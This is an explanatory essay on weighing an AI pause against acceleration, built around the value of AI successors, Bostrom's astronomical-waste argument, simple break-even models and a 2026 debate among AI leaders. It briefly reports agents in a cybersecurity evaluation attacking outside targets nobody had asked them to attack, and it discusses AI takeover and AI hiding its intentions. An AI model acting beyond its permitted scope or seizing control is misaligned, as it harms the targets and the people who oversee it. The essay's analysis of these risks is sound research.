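# The value of AI successors in cost-benefit arguments about pausing or accelerating AI

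## What is weighed when a pause in AI development is assessed

A pause in AI development is a deliberate halt or slowdown in building the most capable AI systems, for a fixed or open period. Its supporters mostly want time to learn how to keep such systems under human control. Its opponents point to the losses from delay, above all in medicine and economic growth, and some want acceleration, meaning faster development than on the present course. Cost-benefit arguments on both sides weigh a lower risk of losing control against the losses from waiting. The result also depends on how good or bad the future would be if AIs took humanity's place in directing it, though these arguments often leave this out.

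In a hypothetical case, Ana and Ben both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent if development continues at full speed, and at 5 percent if the world first pauses for ten years. They also agree that the pause would delay treatments that would have saved a great many lives. Ana favours the pause because she thinks a universe run by AIs would contain almost nothing of value, and that halving the chance of that outcome is worth nearly any delay. Ben thinks an AI civilization would be about as valuable as a human one. He opposes the pause because he thinks it would mainly protect the people alive during a takeover, many of whom would die of disease during the ten-year wait. Better forecasts of takeover would not settle their disagreement, since they already agree on the probabilities and differ over the value of an AI civilization.

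### Takeover, extinction and handover

In an AI takeover, AIs gain lasting control against humanity's will. Humans might survive, perhaps even comfortably, but without any further say in what happens. Human extinction is a separate outcome. An asteroid could kill everyone and leave no civilization behind, whereas AIs that killed everyone might build one. In a handover, humans deliberately give AIs lasting control, whether or not they expect humanity to survive.

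An AI successor is the AI or civilization of AIs that ends up directing the future, however control passes to it. Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for such successors to replace humans. Its weaker form is indifference to replacement. Kulveit (2025), who rejects the view, describes it in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* as a family of ideologies that present replacement as "desirable, heroic, or inevitable". Believing that replacement is inevitable does not by itself make someone a successionist, since they may also think it would be dreadful.

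Kulveit also separates two claims that successionists tend to conflate: that some form of succession may happen eventually and may even be desirable, and that the forms likely to occur if nobody prevents them are good. A wiser and better-organised humanity choosing a handover after long reflection would be very different from humanity losing control because its companies and states could not stop competing. Looking forward to a reflective handover in a few centuries is not, by itself, a reason to be relaxed about a takeover in 2028.

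Relative successor value, or *s*, makes opinions about AI successors easier to compare. It is the value of a future run by AI successors divided by the value of a human-directed one. At 1 the two futures are equally good, at 0 the successors' future is worthless, and below 0 it is worse than nothing, as it might be if it held vast numbers of suffering minds. People who think AI replacing humans would be good put *s* above 1, and those who are neutral put it at about 1. Many others would call replacement a terrible loss but still prefer it to an empty universe, which places *s* between 0 and 1.

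People in that last group will also say that an AI civilization "would have value", but they mean only that it would have more value than nothing, which does not make them successionists. Someone who sets *s* at 0.3 believes that a takeover would lose 70 percent of what the future could have been worth, and can support a pause as firmly as Ana does. *Why I am not a successionist* draws the same line. It finds it understandable to take comfort that other minds will at least outlive a doomed humanity, but objects to the demand that people be happy with their own extinction and choose it. It even accepts a very gradual transformation of humanity in which each generation grows out of the one before and endorses the next. It contrasts this with a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and inherit the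 planet.

### Probability and badness

The expected harm of an AI takeover is its probability multiplied by how bad it would be, so someone can think the expected harm is small either because takeover is unlikely or because it would not be very bad. Suppose Carla gives takeover a 1 percent chance and rates its badness at 100 on some scale, while Dan gives it a 20 percent chance and rates its badness at 5. Both arrive at an expected harm of 1, and both may decide that a pause would do more harm than good. Carla's low probability rests on claims about engineering, incentives and politics, while Dan's low badness rating rests on ethics and a guess about what sort of minds AIs would have. Neither belief implies the other. *Why I am not a successionist*, for instance, treats human extinction as a disaster but the risk of it from AI as low.

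Carla and Dan would respond differently to new evidence of danger. In the summer of 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If that incident raises Carla's estimate of the probability of a takeover from 1 percent to 20, her expected harm rises from 1 to 20, and she may well come to support a pause. Dan already estimated 20 percent, and even certainty of a takeover would raise his expected harm only to 5. Both now say that the danger "doesn't justify a pause", but they may disagree more with each other than either does with people who support one.

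The safety benefit of a pause is how much it lowers the risk, however high the risk is. If takeover were 50 percent likely and extra time did nothing to change that, a pause would only delay any takeover. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says that slowing down made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and so gave researchers little to study. He now thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend them to pursue) could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that the odds depend on how developers build AI systems and how societies govern them, and he therefore rejects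 the picture of AI risk as a roll of dice with fixed odds.

### The ledger

The only large benefit of a pause is a lower risk of takeover. Its size depends on how likely takeover is without the pause, how much safety work the added time would allow, and whether the pause would hold. If only the careful developers stop, or if someone steals the most advanced models in the meantime, the pause could fail to reduce the risk or even increase it. Relative successor value bears on this benefit more directly than on any other item in the assessment, because it helps determine how much is lost in each takeover that the pause averts. It does not determine the whole loss, since Ben, who thinks AI successors would do as well as humans, can still regard the killing of everyone alive as an atrocity.

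An assessment must also count the deaths that faster progress would have prevented and the economic growth lost during the delay. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. How much harm a pause would do depends on which systems it stops. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024) proposes a hard limit on the computation used to train or run any single AI system, and argues that humanity could get nearly all the benefits it wants from systems below the limit. If he is right, even a long pause on the strongest general systems would harm patients rather little, but it would harm them a great deal if the cures need systems above the limit.

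A pause also delays the settlement of space. Stars burn and galaxies drift out of reach in the meantime, and the value lost by starting later is called astronomical waste. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who made the idea known in 2003, concluded from it that safety should come before speed. Unlike the loss of lives, the waste caused by a pause is a tiny share of the total value at stake, because a few years make little difference to a future that may last billions of years.

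The last consideration is the chance that a pause never ends. Aguirre wanted his limit to be indefinite and wrote that humanity should not build superhuman general AI, "Not now, perhaps not ever." Other advocates intend a temporary halt, but the institutions built to enforce it could outlast their purpose, and a public used to the limit may see no reason to lift it. A permanent pause would forgo whatever only advanced AI can provide, which on some views includes most space settlement. The value of AI successors matters here too, because people who rate AI civilizations highly would think a world that never creates one has lost something, even if its humans flourish.

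How much each cost or benefit counts depends on the moral view used in the assessment. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, whoever has it. On this view, an additional happy life is a gain in itself, so the immense populations that might live in the far future outweigh nearly everything that happens to people now. If AI successors have well-being, it would count as much as human well-being.

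Whether AI successors have any value depends on whether they are moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. Most people think a dog is a moral patient and a pocket calculator is not. For utilitarians who equate well-being with pleasure and the absence of pain, only conscious beings qualify, so a galaxy full of unconscious machines would be worth exactly as much as an empty one. Total utilitarians can therefore assign almost any value to AI successors. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (Barnett, 2024) considers three moral perspectives and finds that a significant delay for the sake of alignment looks clearly beneficial from only one, which is not total utilitarianism. This conclusion assumes that AIs acting on their own goals would produce a comparable amount of well-being, which a total utilitarian could doubt.

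On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose, and creating additional happy beings is not itself a gain. The settlement of space and the happiness of AI successors then count for very little. The assessment mainly compares the risk that people now alive might be killed by AIs developed too soon with the risk that they might die of diseases that AI would have cured had it come sooner. This comparison can favor or oppose a pause, depending on the probabilities, and *s* hardly affects the result.

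### The debate in late 2026

During 2026, more of the people who build the most capable AI systems called for a slowdown. Researchers at the leading companies signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei published the first of his two essays on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed him, according to *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), an AFP report in Digital Journal.

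These people do not all want the same thing. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability come into existence in a given jurisdiction. Amodei stresses that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and he still calls a stop or a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. His proposal nevertheless counts as a pause under the broad definition, which includes slowdowns.

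Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, had just joined OpenAI's board when Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with him, *Paul Christiano* (2026), on 16 November. Speaking as a private citizen, he put the risk of AIs taking over or disempowering humanity within the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and higher if developers press on without precautions that slow them down. He wants the companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he fears, they will be unable to slow down later when they see the systems going wrong, because work on a stolen copy would continue without them.

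Two days after the interview appeared, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety asked for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) records the reply of Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink, that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak's objection raises a drawback that the ledger above omits, and it does not depend on any view of AI successors.

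On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay of at least six weeks and that its main purpose was to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

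Governments had required none of this. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios column that Ya Libnan republished, reported no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's legislative plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot.

Most of this dispute concerns probability, timing and enforcement. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel released on 27 November, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind argued that it is too early to pause. He gave roughly a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50 percent. They also disagreed about how well AIs that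 far outnumber and outthink humans would treat them. That question is about how bad the outcome would be for humans, and a person could answer it with complete confidence without having an opinion on the value of the AIs' own future.

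## The astronomical-waste argument and why it favoured safety over speed

Stars are already burning, and almost all of their energy goes unused. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated how many people a spacefaring civilization could have supported with that energy, and so how many potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed. At first sight, this loss is a reason to hurry.

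### The cost of one second

The estimate covers the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which Bostrom credits with roughly 10¹³ stars. He supposes that an advanced civilization could build a planet-sized computer around each star, and takes from the technical literature a figure of 10⁴² operations per second for each one. A human brain, he estimates, performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. If minds can run on computers, the rest is arithmetic:

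- 10¹³ stars at 10⁴² operations per second make 10⁵⁵ operations per second.
- At 10¹⁷ operations per second for each mind, that is enough for 10³⁸ minds at once.
- If a life lasts about a century, 10³⁸ lives go unlived in every century of delay.
- A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, or 10²⁹ in Bostrom's round figure.

Bostrom gives a second estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could house a person. If 10¹⁰ biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and over 10¹³ potential lives are lost with each second of delay, more than a thousand times the number of people now alive. In both estimates, the lives lost are those of people who never come into existence, and Bostrom assumes that these lives would have been worth living.

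On these figures, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity could. That seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible.

### Why the paper does not recommend speed

Extinction is a greater loss than delay because it eliminates all the years there would have been, rather than only some of them. Suppose a settled supercluster supports *L* lives per year and could last *T* years. A delay of *d* years then loses *L* × *d* lives, and a catastrophe that prevents settlement loses *L* × *T*. Lowering the probability of such a catastrophe by one percentage point saves 0.01 × *L* × *T* lives on average, which equals the number lost to a delay of 0.01 × *T* years.

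Since *L* has dropped out, only the length of the future matters. Whether the minds are digital or biological makes no difference, although the two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1 percent of even one billion years is 10 million years. This is why Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

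Ana and Ben think a ten-year pause would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10 percent to 5. In a billion-year future, the pause would use up a hundred-millionth of the time. If a takeover would destroy all the future's value, as Ana nearly believes, the five-point reduction in risk would justify a delay of up to 50 million years.

Later estimates of the loss from delay are even lower. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) calculated how quickly the expansion of space carries galaxies beyond the reach of anything sent from Earth, even light. About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, and roughly three pass out of reach each year. That is thousands of stars every second, but only about one part in 5 billion of the total per year. Ord (2020) had already rejected "a grand strategy of haste" in *The Precipice* because the yearly loss is so small. The EA Forum's encyclopedia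 entry *Astronomical waste* puts the loss at one part in 10 billion per year, following Paul Christiano's 2013 argument that the universe is about 10 billion years old, so it would be surprising if cosmic processes destroyed its usable resources much faster than that.

| Estimate | Basis | Share of the future lost per year | Delay worth one percentage point of risk | Risk reduction that repays a ten-year pause |
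|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | A future of one billion years | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years | 1 in 100 million |
| Ord | Galaxies leaving reach | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years | 1 in 500 million |
| EA Forum | Age of the universe | 1 in 10 billion | 100 million years | 1 in 1 billion |

Ord bases his figure on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating, though he acknowledges some evidence against it. Without the acceleration, distant galaxies would stay reachable for longer and less would be lost through delay. He also doubts that wasted starlight matters much. Stars radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as energy, so the escaped light would be a minor loss to a civilization that mastered the second method.

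### Two meanings of "astronomical waste"

Bostrom used "astronomical waste" for what is lost when settlement comes late. Many writers now use it for what is lost when settlement never happens, for instance because an asteroid has killed everyone. The EA Forum entry lists several examples and suggests calling this second loss "astronomical stakes". In its comparison of the two, a decade's delay might lose a billionth of the attainable value, while a 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe means an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much.

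The confusion matters in arguments about pausing AI because the loss from delay counts against a pause, while the loss from extinction counts in favour of one if the pause makes extinction less likely. "Astronomical waste" below always means the loss from delay.

### Adding up value, and discounting it

Bostrom's argument assumes that value adds up, so that one person's happiness counts for no less because many other people are happy too. Utilitarians accept this, but so can people who also value friendship, noble character or beauty. He thinks it is enough if one significant part of what is good adds up in this way. (For people who see no gain in creating additional happy lives, he reaches a different and more hesitant verdict.)

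Giving up the assumption that value grows in proportion to the number of flourishing galaxies does little to help the case for speed. For someone who thinks one such galaxy would be nearly as good as a billion, losing a few to delay would matter very little, while extinction would still lose all of the future's value. But this person no longer has a reason to let future populations outweigh everyone now alive.

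Discounting, which means giving less weight to later benefits, is a much more serious threat to the argument. Suppose a planner counts well-being 1 percent less for every year it lies in the future. Postponing everything by one year then loses about 1 percent of the total value, so reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies about one year of delay instead of 10 million. Ana's pause would fail this test even on her own view of takeover, because it would lose nearly 10 percent of the future's discounted value and reduce the risk by only five percentage points.

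Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, argues against discounting of this kind. Economists have good reasons to discount money, because it can earn interest and will probably be worth less to richer descendants, but those reasons do not apply to well-being itself. He also cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when somebody else receives a benefit. This seems right, but it is difficult to apply in practice, because without discounting the answer depends on guesses about a future billions of years long.

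### How long the future is likely to last

Another reason to discount the future is that nobody may be there to enjoy it. *Extinction risk and longtermism* describes this as standard practice in economics. Discounting for this reason involves no preference for earlier people over later ones, but it could weaken Bostrom's appeal to a future lasting a billion years.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues this point while accepting a broadly total utilitarian view. He criticises later work, including a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued a cut in risk of one millionth of a percentage point at a hundred million lives. That figure assumes that people today can change humanity's chance of surviving for the next billion years. Thorstad replies that they can mostly change the risk in their own century, and that each later century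 has its own risks. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk to about two in a million per century. Many longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent.

The same correction applies to the 2003 tradeoff between risk and delay. If every century carries the same risk *r*, Thorstad's formula implies that reducing this century's risk by one percentage point adds 0.01/*r* centuries to humanity's expected future. That is five years if *r* is 20 percent and a century if *r* is 1 percent. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years requires an *r* of one in ten million. In the most pessimistic of these cases, 20 percent, Ana's five points would be worth about 25 years. That gain would still exceed the delay from her ten-year pause, but only by a factor of two or three, and other drawbacks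 could easily reverse the result.

The correction matters this much only if the risk stays high. Thorstad mentions the "Time of Perils" hypothesis, on which risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. Settling space could lower it, since a civilization spread over many planets and stars would, as Ord observes, be much harder to destroy than one on a single planet. But he also thinks that war and ideological trouble could spread between settlements, so settling space would not guarantee safety. The hypothesis can support Bostrom's conclusion even if it is improbable. If it has a 10 percent chance of being true, and a billion safe years would follow if it is, a ten-year pause needs to lower the risk by only about one in ten million to be worthwhile. Someone who rejects Bostrom's conclusion because they expect the risk to stay high would therefore have to be almost certain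 that humanity will never become safe.

Thorstad's remaining criticism concerns how many people there will be. Longtermists often multiply the number of people a region could support by the time it could support them, but rich societies have not filled the space available to them. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. He also revises a model by Christian Tarsney that compares spending a million dollars on global health with spending it on human survival. Tarsney assumes that settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and survival is the better use of the money as long as later extinction risk stays below about 1.34 percent per century. If each colony instead takes a thousand years to fill up before it sends out ships, the threshold drops to about 0.145 percent.

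These are good reasons to distrust the claim that any tiny reduction in risk is worth more than saving lives today. They do not give speed an advantage over safety, because smaller populations reduce *L*, which appears on both sides of Bostrom's comparison. (Thorstad also leaves out digital minds, whose numbers need not follow human fertility.)

Much the same is true if settlement proves impossible. A ship between galaxies would have to keep working for millions of years, and Ord thinks the journey would be particularly hard for flesh-and-blood humans. If humans can never leave Earth, a pause doesn't reduce the number of galaxies they can reach. Earth should also stay habitable for roughly another billion years, and 1 percent of that is again 10 million years.

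### When delay does more than postpone

In Bostrom's comparison, a delayed civilization follows the same path it otherwise would have, only later. Ord's chapter on humanity's trajectory shows that the loss from a delay depends heavily on what eventually ends that path. He draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, and the area under it is the total value of the future. A delay shifts the curve to the right. If something outside human control, such as the stars burning out, fixes the end date, a year's delay adds a year at today's level and cuts off a year at the final level. The loss is then the difference between the two levels multiplied by the length of the delay.

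If progress itself brings about the end, because some invention kills everyone soon after its discovery, a year's delay postpones the end too. Humanity then gets an extra year at today's level and loses nothing. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), also by Ord, likens faster progress in this case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. Ord does not assess which kind of ending is more likely. Bostrom's argument concerns an end that progress does not cause, so it may overstate the loss from delay.

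A pause can also change the probability of disaster for reasons unrelated to AI safety research. Suppose pandemics and nuclear war carry an existential risk of 1 percent per century, and advanced AI would have removed it. A ten-year pause then adds about a tenth of a percentage point of risk. That is small compared with Ana's five points, but on Bostrom's figures the expected loss from it is about 100,000 times the loss from the delay itself.

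A pause that never ended would be far worse. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes "crunches", in which human life continues but humanity can never develop beyond its present condition. If Ana's pause had a 5 percent chance of becoming permanent and keeping humanity on Earth, that risk would cancel nearly all of the pause's benefit. She could not dismiss it by arguing that ten years is negligible compared with a billion, because she would be trading one existential risk for another. On Bostrom's premises, then, the value of a pause depends almost entirely on whether it makes a good long-term future more probable, and its length hardly matters as long as it ends.

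### What the definition counts as a catastrophe

The argument so far treats an AI takeover as an existential catastrophe, but Bostrom's definition leaves open whether it is one. In both papers, an existential risk is one that threatens to "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition does not mention humans. AIs built on Earth would be Earth-originating, and AIs able to take over the world would presumably be intelligent. If they killed all humans and then founded a thriving civilization of their own, Earth-originating intelligent life would not have been annihilated.

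Bostrom cannot easily object that machines are not alive, because his figure of 10²⁹ lives lost per second counts minds running on computers. Those minds are simulated humans, and an AI with strange goals might be very different. But any reason to exclude such an AI would have to concern what it is like or what it does, since being made of silicon cannot be enough.

A takeover could more easily count as a catastrophe under the second half of the definition, because an AI civilization might drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life. Whether it would do so depends on what that potential is for. If it is a potential for happiness, knowledge or beauty, an AI civilization rich in these may have fulfilled it, but one whose machines experience nothing and make nothing worthwhile would have wasted it.

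Bostrom does not always follow his own definition of existential risk. Immediately after introducing it in 2002, he writes that an existential risk is one where "humankind as a whole is imperiled". IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* cites this sentence as a sign of a narrower concept, centred on *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom's 2002 paper also lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the disasters in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct. In his example, a superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Read literally, the example does not fit its category, since the superintelligence survives. Bostrom presumably thought that such a machine would achieve nothing of value, which is hard to disagree with, but that judgement does not extend to every AI that might replace humanity.

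Other philosophers have made the wider reading explicit. Ord defines existential risk by the loss of humanity's potential, but in a passage quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity* he says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, says that replacement by artificial intelligence need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the replacements have the intelligence and sentience that make humans morally special. So when she tries to define existential catastrophe as a kind of extinction, she adds "sentient" to Bostrom's phrase. She thinks this definition is still not quite right, because non-sentient AIs might replace humanity and then create large numbers of other beings with very good lives, and that need not be an existential catastrophe either.

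Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a 10-million-year delay applies in full only to AI takeovers that leave nothing of value behind. His maxim, "Minimize existential risk!", therefore does not by itself establish how much to fear an AI takeover.

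## How a value assigned to AI successors changes the sum

If an AI takeover led to a civilization half as good as a human-directed one, preventing it would save half as much value as if the takeover left nothing of value, and the longest delay worth accepting to prevent it would also be halved. The model below extends this reasoning to any value of *s*. It is a simple illustration, not a published result, and it covers only the value of the long-term future, leaving out the people who would die during a pause and the wrong that AIs would do by seizing control.

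### The model

A human-directed future is worth 1, and a future run by AI successors is worth *s*. There are four other quantities:

- *p* is the probability of an AI takeover if there is no pause.
- *r* is the amount by which the pause lowers that probability. If it falls from 10 percent to 5, *r* is 0.05.
- *d* is the length of the pause in years.
- *T* is the number of years over which the future's value builds up. The model assumes that it builds up evenly, so each year of delay loses 1/*T* of the total.

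Without a pause, humans stay in charge with probability 1 − *p* and AIs take over with probability *p*. The future is then worth (1 − *p*) + *ps* on average. A pause shifts a probability of *r* from takeover to human control, which gains *r* times the difference in value, 1 − *s*. It also costs a fraction *d*/*T* of whatever the future is worth. The net gain from pausing is therefore about

*r*(1 − *s*) − (*d*/*T*)[(1 − *p*) + *ps*].

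(The formula is approximate because the delay also postpones the improvement that the pause itself brings. That correction is tiny.)

For Ana's ten-year pause, with *s* at 0 and *T* at a billion years, the gain is 0.05 of a human-directed future and the loss is nine billionths of one. A billion years is a cautious choice for *T*. Ord calculates that the expansion of space will take about 150 billion years to cut the Milky Way's group of galaxies off from its neighbours, and the longer the future, the smaller the fraction of it lost to each year of delay.

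### The longest delay worth accepting

A pause breaks even when the two halves of the formula are equal. If we ignore the small effect of *p*, this happens when *d* = *T* × *r* × (1 − *s*). The table gives the result for a pause that lowers the risk by one percentage point in a billion-year future.

| *s* | Value of the successors' future | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | As bad as a human-directed future is good | 20 million years |
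| 0 | Worthless | 10 million years |
| 0.5 | Half as good | 5 million years |
| 0.9 | Nine-tenths as good | 1 million years |
| 0.999999 | One part in a million worse | 10 years |
| 1 | Equally good | None |
| 1.5 | Half as good again | None |

If AI successors have no value (*s* = 0), the model gives Bostrom's figure of a 10-million-year delay for a one-percentage-point reduction in risk. Even someone who thinks AI successors would achieve nine-tenths of what humans could should accept a delay of a million years for the same reduction.

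Ben regards an AI civilization as "about as valuable" as a human one. If he means exactly as valuable, the ten-year pause gains him nothing and costs a hundred-millionth of the future. If he means 0.99, it gains 0.0005, which is 50,000 times what the delay costs. To oppose the pause because of delayed space settlement, he would need to put *s* above 1 or within two parts in 10 million of it, and nobody can estimate the worth of an unknown civilization to seven decimal places. His actual objection, the deaths during the wait, lies outside the model. (Someone unsure about *s* could try an average, though averaging has problems of its own.)

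If *s* is above 1, a pause lowers expected value even before counting the delay, because it makes the better outcome less likely. At *s* = 1.5, Ana's five-point cut in risk would lower it by 0.025 of the value of a human-directed future. If *s* is below 0, the benefit of a pause grows, because each takeover it averts would have been worse than an empty universe. With *p* at 10 percent and *s* at −9, the expected value of the future is zero, so delay loses nothing.

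Raising the value of successors, *s*, from 0 to 1 removes the whole benefit of a pause but has little effect on the expected loss from delay. If the probability of takeover, *p*, is 10 percent, the loss from each year's delay rises only from 0.9/*T* to 1/*T*. If *p* is 75 percent, the loss quadruples, but it remains very small because it starts at a few billionths.

This reasoning assumes a long future. On Thorstad's argument, if every century carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, Ana's five points are worth only about 25 years of delay. At *s* = 0.6 that falls to ten years, and her pause only breaks even. Someone who expects humanity's future to be short can therefore oppose a pause because of the delay alone, even with *s* well below 1.

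### Digital minds and lost galaxies

Counting digital minds does not by itself favour speed. If human-directed and AI-run futures would both contain such minds, the ratio *s* does not change, and neither does the longest delay worth accepting.

Digital minds change *s* if only one of the two futures would contain them. If humans stayed biological forever, while AI successors built computers across the stars to run digital minds that each mattered as much as a person, *s* would be about 10¹⁵ on Bostrom's figures. But this assumes that humans would never create digital minds themselves, and Bostrom's larger estimate assumes that they would.

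*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the same comparison as Bostrom, arguing against accelerationists who want to reach the stars quickly that we could lose the cosmos through extinction but may lose only a galaxy for each year of delay. It recommends slow development until existential risk is negligible, for example below 0.001 percent per century.

This reply treats a cosmos full of AI successors as lost, which means setting *s* near 0. Some of the accelerationists it addresses see AI as the next step towards settling the cosmos, and they may not agree that anything would be lost. The reply doesn't work against someone who puts *s* at 1, but it still works against someone who puts it at 0.9. At that value, a takeover would waste the equivalent of 2 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, far more than a few years of delay could.

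### How much a pause might lower the risk

Ana and Ben's five percentage points are invented, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger models. Gan takes the scenario's main judgements from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and there is a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control during that time.

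Under the alternative policy, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the same development path up to a year late. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late can repeat its original research with an eighth of its computers instead of half. It can use much of the rest for safety. This policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, which makes *r* 0.67. On those numbers, a year's delay is worthwhile if *s* is more than about two billionths below 1.

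The 8 percent figure depends on how productive safety research is, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured this. At the productivity fitted to the scenario, a company using all its computers for safety would halve the danger every 2.9 months. It would need about 17 months to bring the final model's danger under a fixed monthly ceiling. If research were less than 57 percent as productive as this, no policy could stay under the ceiling and finish within a year of the original schedule.

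The effect of a pause also depends on what the company does with the computers it frees. Gan distinguishes the danger of creating a stronger model from the danger of having an existing one in use, which builds up month by month. A pause stops the first danger while it lasts, but not the second. If all the freed computers went to serving customers, the pause would add months of exposure to the second danger and no safety knowledge, and *r* could be negative.

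### A pause that never ends

The model can also include the risk that a pause becomes permanent. Let *q* be the probability that the pause never ends and the future's value is lost as a result. Leaving out ordinary delay, which is now too small to matter, the net gain is

(1 − *q*) × *r*(1 − *s*) − *q*[(1 − *p*) + *ps*].

Suppose Ana's pause has a 3 percent chance of becoming permanent. At *s* = 0, it still gains 0.0215 of a human-directed future. At *s* = 0.5, it loses about 0.004, because the benefit halves while the expected loss from a permanent pause grows slightly. The gain becomes a loss at an *s* of about 0.42, a value many people could hold without being successionists.

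The next table gives the largest *q* at which a pause is still worthwhile, first with Ana and Ben's probabilities and then with those from Gan's scenario.

| *s* | Risk falls from 10 to 5 percent | Risk falls from 75 to 8 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 percent | 73 percent |
| 0.5 | 2.6 percent | 35 percent |
| 0.9 | 0.5 percent | 6.8 percent |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

People who expect a pause to avert a great deal of danger can thus favor one despite a considerable risk that it becomes permanent, even if they value AI successors fairly highly. For people who expect a modest benefit, a difference of a few percentage points in *q* can determine whether a pause is worthwhile.

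*q* should include only the additional risk of permanence that comes from pausing. If an AI disaster during full-speed development might also provoke a permanent ban, that possibility counts against going ahead.

The assumption that a permanent pause is worth nothing may also be too pessimistic. It is nearly right if humanity without advanced AI would face a 0.1 percent chance of extinction every year, since it would then survive for about a thousand years on average. But if Aguirre is right that weaker systems can give people most of what they want, a permanently paused humanity might still do well. When *s* is 0.5 and *q* is 3 percent, the pause becomes worthwhile again if a permanently paused humanity would achieve about 15 percent of its potential.

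### Would a pause become permanent?

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a pause intended to be brief could become indefinite. He pointed to Germany, where a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a plan to abandon it altogether. Bans on human cloning have also lasted, although scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Barnett thought an AI pause would probably be extended by default, because developers might never be able to prove that a system is not hiding its intentions. Governments would have another reason to hesitate if computing power accumulated during the pause, because lifting it would then cause a sudden jump in capability.

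Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. This estimate differs from *q* because such restrictions could eventually end and could arise without anyone campaigning for a pause. He mentioned the possibility that humanity never builds advanced AI, but gave more weight to what enforcement would require. As training becomes cheaper, he argued, only a world government with intrusive surveillance could sustain a ban for more than a few decades. That requirement makes a long pause look worse, but it also makes a permanent one harder to achieve.

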